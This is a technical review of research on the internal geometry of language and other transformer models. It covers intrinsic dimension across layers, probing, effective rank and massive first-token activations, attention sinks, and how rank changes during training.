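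### Rise and fall in protein and image models

*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) measured intrinsic dimension across the layers of transformers trained on protein sequences or images. It averaged the hidden states of each sequence to get one point per protein or image. In three protein models of increasing size, the dimension rose to about 20, 25 and 32 within roughly the first third of the layers. It then fell to between 5 and 7, stayed there for much of the network and rose again near the output. In the image models, the dimension peaked at 25 to 32, and in the two larger ones it then dipped to about 22 before a second, shallower peak.

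To find where meaningful structure appeared, Valeriani and colleagues measured how many of each item's nearest neighbours shared its label. For proteins, the label was a family of distant relatives with similar structures but very different sequences. About 80% of neighbours matched on the low plateau, compared with 40% in the last hidden layer. In the image models, matches were also most frequent near the dip, about 40% of the way through the layers. Valeriani and colleagues concluded that semantic content is greatest where the dimension reaches a minimum after its first peak. A preliminary test on Llama 2 70B, a language model, with sentence sentiment as the label, gave the same result.

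### The peak in five language models

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues came to a different conclusion for language in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024, later published at ICLR 2025). They studied versions of OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters, each with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 coordinates. They drew 50,000 passages of 20 words or punctuation marks from each of three text collections (novels, Wikipedia articles and a broad mixture called the Pile). They used only the hidden state of each passage's last token, because in these models only that token has access to the whole passage. They estimated the dimension with GRIDE, usually with k around 32, and found that halving or doubling k barely changed the curves.

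The intrinsic dimension was in the tens at most, far below the hidden states' 4,096 dimensions. In four of the five models, it began to rise around layer 6 or 7, peaked, and had mostly fallen by layer 20. OPT's peak came later, at about layers 17 to 23. All five models had a second peak near the output, lower than the first except in OLMo, where the two were equal. Smaller and larger versions of Pythia also had the first peak.

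Cheng and colleagues then shuffled the tokens of each collection and cut new passages from the result, which kept the frequency of every word but destroyed grammar and coherence. On these passages, the dimension stayed low through all the layers. They also followed Pythia through training and found that the dimension grew and the peak became sharper. They say untrained models have no peak, but the earliest checkpoint they list is step 512 of 143,000, after some training. This gap matters less because Valeriani and colleagues measured their largest image model before its first training step and found a flat curve.

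A further measure, information imbalance, shows how much the arrangement of the passages changes between two layers, or between two models. For each passage, find its nearest neighbour in space A, then look up how that neighbour ranks by distance in space B. With N passages,

Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × the average rank in B.

The result is near 0 when nearest neighbours in A remain neighbours in B, and near 1 when they are scattered at random. Nearest neighbours at the peak did not reliably predict neighbours in the first layer, so the layers had largely discarded the arrangement of the input. But neighbours at the peak did predict neighbours at the peaks of other models, so separately trained networks had arranged the same passages in similar ways.

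### What probes read before and after the peak

To find out what these layers contain, Cheng and colleagues trained a small nonlinear probe on every layer for each of five tasks. Two tasks tested surface features of a sentence: its length, and which of 1,000 listed words it contained. In the other three, the probe had to detect two adjacent words in the wrong order, two clauses in an implausible order, or a noun or verb replaced by a random one.

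Probe accuracy on sentence length began to fall sharply at or shortly before the start of the peak. Accuracy on word content fell after the first few layers and partly recovered after the peak, perhaps because the model was preparing to produce a specific word. On the three tasks about grammar and meaning, accuracy was generally at or near its highest within the peak. The probes performed at chance when the labels were random, so they were not simply memorising the examples.

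Linear probes gave a similar result on two practical tasks, classifying film reviews as positive or negative and identifying toxic comments. In all five models, their accuracy levelled off within the peak and stayed high in later layers. The peak was measured on passages unrelated to either task, so a researcher could find it with unlabelled text and start probing there.

Intrinsic dimension and probe accuracy match best in the layers before the peak. After the peak the dimension falls, but accuracy on grammar and meaning stays fairly constant. Two layers with the same dimension, one before the peak and one after it, can therefore differ greatly in what a probe can decode from them. The rise in dimension helps locate the layers where some of the more abstract properties become decodable, but the dimension itself does not measure legibility. The peak marks no boundary for tense or for the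 number of the subject and object, because probe accuracy on these was near its ceiling in every layer. Cheng and colleagues left these tests out for that reason, and they suspected that the probes could exploit accidental cues in the data.

This partly resolves the disagreement with Valeriani and colleagues, who located semantic content in the dip. Nearest neighbours share a label only if the labelled property strongly affects the distances between points, whereas a trained probe can succeed using a direction that contributes little to those distances. When the dimension is high, many properties may affect the distances, so a probe can read each of them although none determines which points are neighbours. When the dimension falls, a few properties may dominate the distances. Cheng and colleagues cite the neighbour-based classifier as a possible reason for the difference, along with the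 averaging over tokens. Applying both methods to the same language models and labels would test this explanation, but nobody has done so yet.

### Different sentences at the same layer

If we compare two kinds of sentence at the same layer, depth cannot explain any difference between them. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, did this in six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They first found the peak again using 100-word Wikipedia passages, then used its location as a reference point for three contrasts.

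The first contrast joins four short clauses with either "and" or "that". "That" places one clause inside another, as in "The blacksmith is babbling that the politicians are doubting", while "and" puts them side by side. The second compares "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting", where a clause interrupts the main one, with "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting". The third compares ambiguous sentences with unambiguous ones. In "The friend of the mother who gave birth got cold", either woman could have given birth, but if "boy" replaces "friend", only the mother could have.

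| Harder sentences | Where their dimension is higher | Surprisal in Llama 3, easier and harder | Effect of removing a layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested clauses | From just before or within the peak onwards; earlier in Qwen | 5.39 and 5.65 | Tends to be larger for nested clauses |
| Interrupted main clause | Mostly before the peak | 7.74 and 7.98 | No clear difference |
| Ambiguous attachment | Slightly higher at most depths | 6.07 and 6.11 | No clear difference |

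Nesting gives the clearest separation. Baroni and colleagues plot curves and give no effect sizes, but with four clauses the gap is strong in all six models. It is usually weaker with three clauses and slight or absent with two. The gap for ambiguity is generally small. For interrupted sentences, the curves meet after the peak, and in four models the supposedly easier sentences then have the higher dimension. Baroni and colleagues suggest that this is because the last token of an easier sentence lies inside the extra clause, which would mean that the choice of token can reverse the result.

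The harder sentences were also less predictable. In every model, they had higher average surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. Predictability alone doesn't explain the effects on dimension, though, because nesting and interruption raise Llama's surprisal by almost the same amount, 0.26 and 0.24, but affect dimension at different depths.

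Baroni and colleagues also removed one layer at a time and counted how often the model still predicted the same next token. In four of the six models, removing layers in the peak changed predictions for nested sentences particularly often. In Qwen this effect came just after the peak, and in Gemma removing layers in the peak changed predictions more often for the sentences joined by "and". These results support the idea that layers near the peak matter for nesting. They don't show that the dimension itself matters, because removing a layer removes everything the layer does. They also don't connect the changed predictions to a direction identified as representing nesting.

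### Entropy points the other way

In another comparison of geometry with performance, the relationship seems to have the opposite sign. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested hidden states on 32 tasks, such as grouping scientific papers by field. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

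Skean and colleagues' main geometric measure, prompt entropy, uses all the token vectors from a single text. It is the logarithm of the effective rank computed from the normalised squared singular values, without centring the vectors. The effective rank computed from the singular values themselves is always at least as large, as in the earlier example with values 10, 1, 1 and 1, but they state the reverse.

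In Pythia-410M, prompt entropy fell in the middle layers, and lower entropy was associated with better task scores. Cheng and colleagues had found high intrinsic dimension in the middle layers of larger Pythia models. Both results can be true because prompt entropy describes the tokens within one text, while their intrinsic dimension describes the last tokens of thousands of texts. The tokens of one text may lie close to a single line, or one token with a massive activation may dominate their spectrum, even if the last tokens of different texts vary in many independent ways.

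Randomizing text also affects entropy and intrinsic dimension differently. When Skean and colleagues replaced tokens with random ones from the vocabulary, entropy rose, mainly in the first few layers. Shuffling whole collections of text lowered the intrinsic dimension in Cheng and colleagues' models. The procedures differ, since only shuffling preserves word frequencies, but a researcher who took higher values on both measures to mean more structure in the text would misread entropy.

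A good middle layer also doesn't require an entropy dip. Intermediate layers did best in both BERT, where entropy stayed high throughout, and Mamba, where the entropy curve was much flatter than Pythia's. In Pythia-410M, the measure most strongly associated with task scores was DiME, which measures how well the representations of two garbled copies of the same text match, compared with those of copies of different texts. Unlike entropy, DiME depends on which representations come from the same text.

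### What the controls rule out

Depth could explain much of the match between dimension and probe accuracy. Each layer adds an update to the hidden state it receives, so most measurements change gradually from layer to layer, and two gradual curves can easily turn at about the same place. For the same reason, the layers are not independent observations. In the larger protein models, Valeriani and colleagues found that consecutive layers on the plateau shared over 90% of their nearest neighbours. A standard approximation for the effective number of observations in n layers is

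n(1 − ab) / (1 + ab),

where a and b are the correlations between adjacent layers for the two curves. If both are 0.9, a model with 32 layers provides only about 3.4 independent observations.

Shuffled text answers part of this objection. It passes through the same layers with the same weights, but the dimension stays low, so depth and architecture cannot produce the peak by themselves. The training checkpoints also show that the model acquires the peak during training. Neither control establishes a direct connection with probe accuracy. Shuffling destroys the word order and clause order that the probes test, and Cheng and colleagues report the dimension at early checkpoints but not the accuracy. Even if both rose together, a common cause would remain likely because training changes so much at once.

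OPT offers better evidence that the peak is linked to what probes find. Its intrinsic dimension peaks about ten layers later than in the other models, and probes also get worse at recovering sentence length, and better at recovering grammar and meaning, in later layers. A fixed effect of depth would not predict this delay. But OPT is only one model, and a slower build-up of context could delay both the peak and the changes in probe results even if neither depends on the other.

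Comparisons between models otherwise provide only weak statistical evidence. Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.65 between the depth at which the peak starts and surprisal (p = 0.01), so earlier peaks went with lower surprisal. The correlation between the peak's height and surprisal was −0.46 (p = 0.09). Each calculation used 15 points, one for each model and text collection. But each model's peak started at nearly the same depth in all three collections, so the evidence for the first correlation is closer to five observations, one per model. With five observations, only a perfect rank correlation would reach the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test.

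A high dimension also isn't enough to identify the structure that produces it. In the study by Baroni and colleagues, longer inputs mostly had higher dimensions, whatever their grammar. The study's nested and flat sentences contain the same varying nouns and verbs, so the higher dimension for nested sentences could come from the model representing the hierarchy. It could also mean that the last token retains more information about the earlier words when "that" connects them. Training probes to recover those words from the last token of both kinds of sentence would help distinguish the two explanations.

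Cheng and colleagues propose a more direct test: constraining the dimension of chosen layers and observing how language processing changes. Any effect could be attributed to the dimension itself only if several different ways of reaching the same value affected the probes equally.

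## How one very large token vector lowers effective rank

Language models that predict each token from the text before it, often called decoders, tend to have one dominant direction in their middle layers. Razzhigaev and colleagues measured the top-direction share at each layer in models including OPT, Llama 2, GPT-2 and Falcon, and found that it rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell. In BERT and other encoders, which use the text on both sides of a token, the share changed little with depth. In two decoders with saved checkpoints, Bloom-3B and Pythia-2.8B, it grew during training and then levelled off.

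A single token with a very large vector can produce the bell-shaped curve. The curve is therefore not enough to show that a decoder compresses all its information about a text into a few directions and spreads it out again before the output.

### One long vector, one large singular value

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove this with a short argument. Call the first token's hidden state x₀, its squared length M, and the total squared length of all the other tokens R. Let α be the fraction of R that lies along the direction of x₀. Then

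σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

The line through x₀ collects all of M and a fraction α of R, and σ₁² is what the best line collects, so it must be at least as large. Dividing by the total, M + R, gives a lower limit for the top-direction share:

top-direction share ≥ (c + α)/(c + 1), with c = M/R.

If c is 100, the share is at least 0.99, even when every other token is at right angles to the first. A high share also limits the entropy of the normalised squares. If p is the lower limit above, the entropy is greatest when the remaining 1 − p is spread evenly over the other r − 1 directions, so once p is large

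entropy ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1).

This limit goes to zero as p approaches 1, and the effective rank computed from the squares then approaches 1 as well.

The ratio c depends on the number of other tokens. If one vector is 100 times as long as the rest, c is about 100 in a text of 100 tokens but only about 1 in a text of 10,000, so the same model can look much less compressed on longer texts. Centring does little to reduce the large vector's influence, because if only one of n vectors has a component along some direction, subtracting the mean removes just 1/n of the squared length along that direction. Razzhigaev and colleagues centre their batches, but in a batch of 4,096 vectors, one vector 1,000 times as long as the others would still push the share above 0.99. They don't separate first tokens from the rest, so first tokens may account for much of their bell-shaped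 curve.

### One hundred tokens at right angles

Suppose a text has 100 tokens whose hidden states are all at right angles to one another. The first has length 1,000 and the other 99 have length 10. The singular values are then the lengths. Their squares add up to 1,009,900, of which the first token contributes 1,000,000, so the top-direction share is 0.99. The effective rank is about 20 using normalised singular values and about 1.1 using their normalised squares. Without the first token, the 99 remaining singular values are equal, and the effective rank is 99 by either method.

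For comparison, we can keep the long token but replace the other 99 with identical copies of one vector, still of length 10 and at right angles to the long token.

| Measure | 100 orthogonal tokens | The same without the long token | Long token and 99 identical ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-direction share | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Effective rank, singular values normalised | 20 | 99 | 1.4 |
| Effective rank, squares normalised | 1.1 | 99 | 1.06 |
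| Mean cosine | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |

If the 99 ordinary tokens were identical instead of orthogonal, a probe could no longer tell them apart, but the top-direction share would stay the same and the effective rank computed from squared singular values would hardly change. The effective rank computed from the singular values themselves would fall from 20 to 1.4, so it keeps some information about the ordinary tokens.

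The mean cosine ignores vector length, so it is zero with or without the long token. Two papers that define anisotropy differently could therefore report it as 0 and 0.99 for the same 100 orthogonal tokens, and both would be correct.

The usual rule that centring brings the mean cosine close to zero also fails here, because it assumes vectors of similar length. The long vector shifts the mean by 10 along its own direction, which equals the length of an ordinary token vector. Centring therefore gives each ordinary token a component of −10 along that direction, which raises the mean cosine from 0 to about 0.47.

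### How the first token becomes so long

Real decoders come close to this example. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tracked the first token's vector through six models on about 7,500 school mathematics problems. The vector's length typically jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the early layers, and entropy fell at the same point. They standardised the length and entropy curves and correlated their changes from each layer to the next. The correlation averaged −0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.18 across models. Llama 3 8B was an outlier because its first token's vector is very long in almost every layer, which leaves few changes to correlate.

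The correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Most changes are small, so it mainly reflects one or two large jumps that coincide, and the theorem guarantees that entropy falls once the first token's vector is long enough. The close match between the theorem's bounds and the measurements is more informative. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the bounds nearly equal the measured values, so the first token accounts for almost all of the low entropy there. Gemma 7B reaches the same imbalance differently, starting with a long first-token vector and shortening the other tokens' vectors in the early layers.

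*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced the jump to one layer in each of ten models, somewhere between layers 2 and 7. In Qwen3-4B it happens in layer 7. First, a normalisation step rescales the hidden state and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Some of these weights are unusually large, and the first token's values are concentrated on the same coordinates. Then the feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, amplifies the result. Later layers only add updates to the hidden state, so the massive activation persists.

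In some models, the vector grows large in more than one step. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found several stages of growth in Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, located the growth in one or two early blocks, counting the attention and feed-forward halves of a layer as separate blocks. They found two in Qwen2.5 7B, for which Shi and colleagues list only layer 4.

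When Sun and colleagues put each vocabulary item first in the input to seven models, at least 98% of the items developed massive activations, so the choice of first word hardly matters. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same fixed linear map to it in every text. That map turns its hidden state towards a direction that the feed-forward network strongly amplifies. Near the output, a few blocks cancel the massive activations by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the activations appear in block 4 of 64 and disappear in block 62. If the top-direction share depended on these activations, it would rise early, stay high and fall near the end, much like the curve Razzhigaev and colleagues found.

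### Attention sinks and the effect of deletion

The long vector usually accompanies an attention sink, a token that receives much of the attention regardless of its meaning. Each of a layer's attention heads assigns weights to the tokens it can see, and these weights must sum to one. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that a head must therefore put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant, and that the first token is the only one every token can see.

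To test whether massive activations cause both the sinks and the low entropy, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted the feed-forward network's contribution to the first token in the layers where that token's vector suddenly lengthens. In Llama 3 8B, one deletion kept the vector within twice the length of the others. No sinks formed, and entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the compression disappeared only after deletions at every stage of the vector's growth. Massive activations are less closely linked to sinks than to low entropy, since in some models the sinks persisted after entropy had recovered.

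The amount of compression the deletion removed depends on the unit of entropy. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues give entropy in bits, and 0.5 bits corresponds to an effective rank of about 1.4. But they also label the plotted quantity "normalised entropy". If that means entropy divided by its maximum, 0.5 corresponds to an effective rank of about 32 in a text of 1,000 tokens.

The deletion also changes the other tokens, because they attend to the first one. A simpler check would leave the model unchanged, drop the first row of the matrix and recompute the entropy. If the entropy then stayed high through the middle layers, the compression would be confined to the first token.

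*Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) reports that effective rank and related measures, computed from centred hidden states, also help predict whether a sink will appear within the next few layers, adding information that current attention weights don't supply. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) studied a learned gate that scales down the output of attention. The gate weakened the sink's effect on that output and raised the output's effective rank. They measured attention outputs, so the size of the effect on hidden states may differ.

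### High intrinsic dimension in the same layers

Cheng and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers, where effective rank can be close to 1. Both can be true because intrinsic dimension depends only on near neighbours, and a very long vector isn't a near neighbour of any other token. In the example with 100 orthogonal tokens, the ordinary ones are all about 14 apart, while the long one is about 1,000 from the rest. Each token's two nearest neighbours are equally far away, so r₂/r₁ is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the estimated dimension is infinite, with or without the long token. Real data doesn't have exact ties like these, but the example shows how a set of tokens can look very high-dimensional locally while its effective rank from squares is 1.1.

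The two measures also use different tokens, since Cheng and colleagues sample only the last token, which leaves out the first. Their samples may still include a few long vectors, because full stops can also develop massive activations, but these would have little effect on the neighbours of the other points.

Intrinsic dimension and the top-direction share can rise together, even when both are measured on the same kind of data. Razzhigaev and colleagues computed both from all tokens and averaged intrinsic dimension across layers. Early in training, intrinsic dimension rose sharply while the top-direction share was also growing. Intrinsic dimension later fell, which they interpret as the model refining its representations into more compact concepts. They didn't test whether people could identify any such concepts.

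The distinction also affects how to explain why probes do well in middle layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained linear classifiers on several question-answering tasks and on sentiment, which tended to do best between 25% and 75% of the way through the network. They suggest that compression helps by concentrating useful features in a low-dimensional space. The theorem doesn't support this, because the entropy can collapse while the other tokens still fill 99 dimensions. The massive activation might help indirectly, by creating a sink that limits how much the other tokens mix, but that explanation concerns attention, not the dimension of the features.

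### Compression from the smallest directions

A cloud of token vectors can also look compressed because of the directions in which it varies least. In *Compression Hacking*, Zang, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied 18 open models from three families, using the eigenvalues λₖ of the covariance matrix. They define compression as −½ Σ log λₖ and anisotropy as the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, which is a third definition of anisotropy.

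The logarithm gives every proportional change the same weight. Reducing an eigenvalue from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸ adds 2.3 to the compression score, as much as making the largest eigenvalue 100 times smaller. Many directions that contribute almost nothing to the total variance can therefore make a model look highly compressed. Zang and colleagues regard these directions as noise and call the effect compression hacking.

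To separate compression from anisotropy, they replace each eigenvalue λ with

(1 − β)λ + βλ₁,

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue and β is 0.9 by default. The rank correlation between compression and average performance on six benchmarks then rises from 0.48 to 0.97. Their uncorrected anisotropy measure already reaches 0.70, although their text places it below 0.5.

The correction is so strong that it hardly isolates compression. Every corrected eigenvalue lies between 0.9 and 1 times the largest, so the corrected score depends almost entirely on λ₁ and the number of coordinates. Zang and colleagues defend their choice of β partly by the high correlation it gives with the same benchmark scores, which makes the 0.97 correlation less convincing as a test. Another of their refined measures, −Σ λₖ log λₖ, reaches a correlation of 0.91. When the eigenvalues sum to one, this measure is the logarithm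 of effective rank, so a higher "compression" score means a more evenly spread cloud. These results link spectra to performance but don't show whether the better models contain more structure that people can name.

### Does the long vector count?

If later layers use the very large vector, the low effective rank describes a real property of the model, and dropping the token would hide it. There is good evidence that later layers do use it. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that limiting the three largest massive coordinates increased prediction error in every model tested, though on only eight sequences. Shi and colleagues masked all coordinates of the first token's input to attention in Qwen3-4B, starting at the layer where massive activations emerge, and the average score on five benchmarks fell from 64.4 to 37.9.

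The function doesn't require such a long vector, however. When Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the model with all those coordinates masked, the average was 62.2. Sun and colleagues trained models of 7 billion parameters from scratch with different kinds of normalisation:

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, before each block | 10.1 | 46% | 3,818 |
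| Also after each block | 9.8 | 45% | 520 |
| Also after each block, with input normalised only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42% | 92 |
| Elementwise squashing function | 10.0 | 61% | 153 |

The four models predict text about equally well and all have sinks, but their largest activations differ by a factor of about 40. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations act like stored parameters, because normalisation turns the hidden states of the affected tokens into nearly the same vector in every text. Such a vector can be useful to the model while containing almost no information about the current text.

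The reply is therefore right about the matrix as a whole. Low effective rank can lead researchers to legible structure of the strictest grade, since they can name the sink, find the layer where the long vector arises, delete the vector and observe what changes. But they can learn little from it about the other tokens, which contain most of what they look for with probes and SAEs. Reporting the first token's share of the total squared length separately from the effective rank of the remaining tokens would distinguish the sink's effect from the geometry of the other tokens.

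The models that Sun and colleagues trained could also be used to test directly whether effective rank tracks legibility. The theorem guarantees a large top-direction share only when the first token's vector is very long, so effective rank could differ greatly between models that predict text equally well. If probes and SAE descriptions worked equally well in all of these models, the differences in effective rank would be unrelated to how legible the models are.

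## Effective rank during training and across 108 controlled models

Training choices other than normalisation can also change effective rank. It varies with routine settings, such as how many texts a model processes before each weight update, and it rises and falls within a single training run. Several researchers have compared these changes with how well models predict text, answer questions and learn new tasks.

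### Three phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues tracked effective rank during the pretraining of two open model families, OLMo-2 (1 and 7 billion parameters) and Pythia (160 million to 12 billion). At each saved checkpoint, they ran 15,000 web texts through the model and took the final layer's hidden state for each text's last token. They then computed the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of these hidden states. Because they sampled only last tokens, a massive activation on the first token could not dominate the result.

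They also measured how steeply the eigenvalues fall. If the k-th largest eigenvalue is roughly proportional to

k^(−α),

a larger α means that fewer directions hold most of the variance. With 1,000 directions, the effective rank is about 180 when α is 1 but only about 5 when α is 2. The exponent helps in comparing models of different widths, because effective rank depends on width too. With 2,000 directions and α still at 1, it would be about 280.

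The training loss fell almost steadily, but effective rank changed direction twice. It dropped sharply while the training schedule raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. It then grew two- to threefold, and fell again as variance concentrated in the leading directions. Li and colleagues call these phases "warmup", "entropy-seeking" and "compression-seeking". Both model families went through them, and the intermediate layers followed the same sequence as the last layer. OLMo-2 7B showed signs of further expansion and compression after the third phase.

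### Memorisation peaks as rank rises

To find out what the models learned in each phase, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of a simple counting model. The counting model finds the longest stretch of the preceding text that also occurs in the training corpus, then predicts whatever usually followed it there. About 72% of these stretches were at most four tokens long, so its predictions mostly reflect short phrases. The memorisation score is the rank correlation between the two models' probabilities for the answers to trivia questions. A high score means the language model's predictions resemble the statistics of short phrases, and doesn't show that it can recite whole documents.

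In Pythia models from 1 to 12 billion parameters, the score rose while effective rank was rising and peaked towards the end of that phase. It then levelled off or fell slightly as effective rank fell. Memorisation of short phrases therefore coincided with rising effective rank. Kulkarni and colleagues summarise this result the wrong way round, associating memorisation with low effective rank and generalisation with high.

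Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both expansion and compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model must produce the answer itself, rose mostly during compression, which Li and colleagues attribute to better use of long contexts. A model can therefore have the same effective rank at a point in each phase but be much more accurate on TriviaQA during compression.

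Li and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a toy model with a linear feature extractor and a linear classifier, trained by gradient descent. The phases appeared only when some classes were more common than others and there were fewer feature dimensions than classes, as in real language models. If either condition was missing, effective rank grew and then levelled off. In their analysis, each singular value grows at a rate proportional to its current size, so directions that are already large tend to absorb new information. The toy model contains no grammar or facts, so seeing the same phases in a language model is weak evidence that it has learned either.

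In a preliminary test on real models, accuracy depended much more on the smaller directions of the hidden states than on the dominant ones. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten leading principal components, accuracy on SciQ fell from 84% to 23% in Pythia-1B and from 97% to 16% in OLMo-2 7B. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. Removing the leading components instead had little effect. Because the test intervenes on hidden states, it provides some evidence about which directions the models use, but it doesn't identify what any of the smaller directions represent.

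### Rank during post-training

Li and colleagues measured effective rank through three stages of training after pretraining in Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1. Effective rank rose while the model learned to imitate example responses, and again while the model learned from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. It fell during the last stage, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

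As effective rank fell, the model's answers narrowed. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than the earlier version when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256. This suggests that the later version explored fewer kinds of solution. But effective rank was only one of many things that changed at each stage, including the training data and the objective.

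A test on OLMo-2 1B checkpoints has a similar problem. Checkpoints with more pretraining had higher effective rank. After fine-tuning on one set of dialogues, they did better than earlier ones on similar dialogues but worse on a different set. Longer pretraining could have caused both the higher rank and the poorer transfer. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

### Does collapse warn of a new ability?

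If effective rank changed before a model acquired an ability, researchers could use it as a warning. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) tested whether this happens in six transformers with 405,000 to 151 million parameters. Each learned eight tasks at once, including copying, sorting and addition, at three levels of difficulty. Billa computed a separate effective rank for each task from the final layer's hidden states on 200 examples, normalising the singular values themselves. Billa counted a task as acquired once the model answered at least half the examples correctly at three checkpoints in a row.

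In every model, the effective rank for each task fell to a minimum within roughly the first 200 to 1,000 training steps and then recovered. The models learned the three hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication) later. At the middle level of difficulty, this order held in all six models, and again when Billa repeated the training from different random starting weights. In a broader count, the order held in 89% of cases rather than 100% for two of the larger models, apparently because that count includes easier versions of the tasks.

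The near-perfect record partly follows from how Billa sorted the tasks. Billa counts tasks as easy if models typically acquired them within 2,500 steps, and as hard if they took longer. Effective rank always reached its minimum by about step 1,000, so the minimum, like any other event that early, was almost bound to precede the hard tasks. For example, the learning rate stopped rising at step 1,000, and no model acquired a hard task at the middle level until step 2,600. In the smallest model, two noisier measures based on gradients and the curvature of the loss also had perfect records.

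The cases where the order fails are more informative:

- Models acquired the easy tasks during the collapse itself, often leaving no gap between the change in geometry and the change in ability.
- Among tasks of similar difficulty, effective rank predicted the order in which models acquired them no better than chance.
- Seven standard tests on Pythia, including grammar and factual recall, showed the early collapse but no consistent gap before the ability.
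- If acquisition means that the log-probability of the correct answer has completed half its eventual rise, the collapse came first in only 22% of the hard cases in the 85-million-parameter model. Accuracy is usually below 15% at that point, so Billa prefers the stricter definition.

The clearest example of a false alarm comes from a logic test in which the model must work out the order of several items from clues. In Pythia-2.8B, effective rank on this task reached its minimum at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000, while accuracy stayed at zero until step 10,000 and then climbed to 50% by the end of training. Pythia-410M went through almost the same collapse and recovery, but its accuracy peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%. A forecast based only on effective rank would have been the same for both models.

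Billa's probes, which predict the correct output token from the hidden state, come closer to measuring human-legible structure. Just before the models acquired a task, the probes' accuracy was much higher than the models', but the two scores aren't directly comparable. The probe is scored on each token, while the model's answer counts only if every token is right. On addition, the smallest model's accuracy was 43% while the probe's was 75%. If each digit of a three-digit answer is right 75% of the time, independently of the others, the whole answer is right 42% of the time, so the probe may have found nothing that the model wasn't already using. Copying five digits gives better evidence that the probe was ahead. The model's accuracy was near zero and the probe's was 81%, which by the same calculation would give about 35% of whole answers. Billa also notes that probes do well on some tasks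 even when the model's weights are random.

For modular arithmetic, effective rank fell to a minimum of about 2 in models of every size. Billa connects this with earlier work showing that networks can solve such problems by placing numbers on a circle, which needs two dimensions. Billa did not test whether the hidden states formed a circle, though. At the middle level of difficulty, the minimum came thousands of steps before the models could do modular arithmetic, so it cannot describe their finished solution.

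### One setting at a time

Checkpoints of one model differ in everything the model has learned between them. Kulkarni and colleagues instead trained 108 small OLMo-style models, 18 at each of six sizes from 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings. They varied the batch size (the number of text sequences processed per weight update), the weight decay (how strongly training shrinks the weights), the learning rate and its final value, and the amount of training text. For each model, they computed the effective rank of the output (or unembedding) matrix, which is used to score possible next tokens, and expressed it as a percentage of its maximum.

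Their main runs and some extra comparisons give the following pattern:

| Change in training | Effective rank of output matrix | Prediction error (loss) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Rises, mostly in small models | Falls, then rises again |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Lowest with weak decay in the 4M and 8M models, with moderate decay in larger ones |
| Different peak learning rate | Changes little | Changes a lot |
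| Higher final learning rate | Rises | Rises |
| More training text | Rises | Falls |
| Same matrix for input and output | Rises at all three sizes tested | Rises at 4M and 28M, falls at 75M |

Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that small batches lower effective rank because common words dominate each update. These updates push many rows of the output matrix in similar directions, and rare words appear too seldom to counteract them. Larger batches average over more words and preserve more directions, but increasing the batch size beyond a certain point doesn't improve the loss.

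More training text appears to improve both quantities. But as Kulkarni and colleagues increased the text from 8 to 128 billion tokens, they also raised the batch size from 32 to 512 to keep the number of training steps manageable. Some of the rise in effective rank may therefore come from the larger batches.

A rise in effective rank can accompany better or worse performance. Using one matrix for both input and output in the 75-million-parameter model raised effective rank from 85% to 88% and improved the loss from 4.62 to 4.59. The same design change in the 4-million-parameter model raised effective rank from 49% to 56% but worsened the loss from 6.68 to 6.78.

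Models with similar losses can also have very different effective ranks. Among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, effective rank ranged from 40% to 80%. In the smallest models, it ranged from 10% to 80% at a loss of about 6.5. Conversely, models trained on different text can have similar effective ranks. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained models on C4, a collection of web pages, instead of the more varied Pile, effective rank changed by less than two percentage points.

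### What the correlations leave out

Across all 108 models, higher effective rank in the output matrix went with lower loss. The correlation mostly disappears once one accounts for the training settings:

| Statistic | Rank correlation with loss | After controlling for settings |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, output matrix | −0.70 | −0.13 |
| Mean cosine, output matrix | 0.60 | −0.17 |
| Effective rank, final hidden states | 0.77 | −0.12 |
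| Mean cosine, final hidden states | 0.39 | −0.03 |

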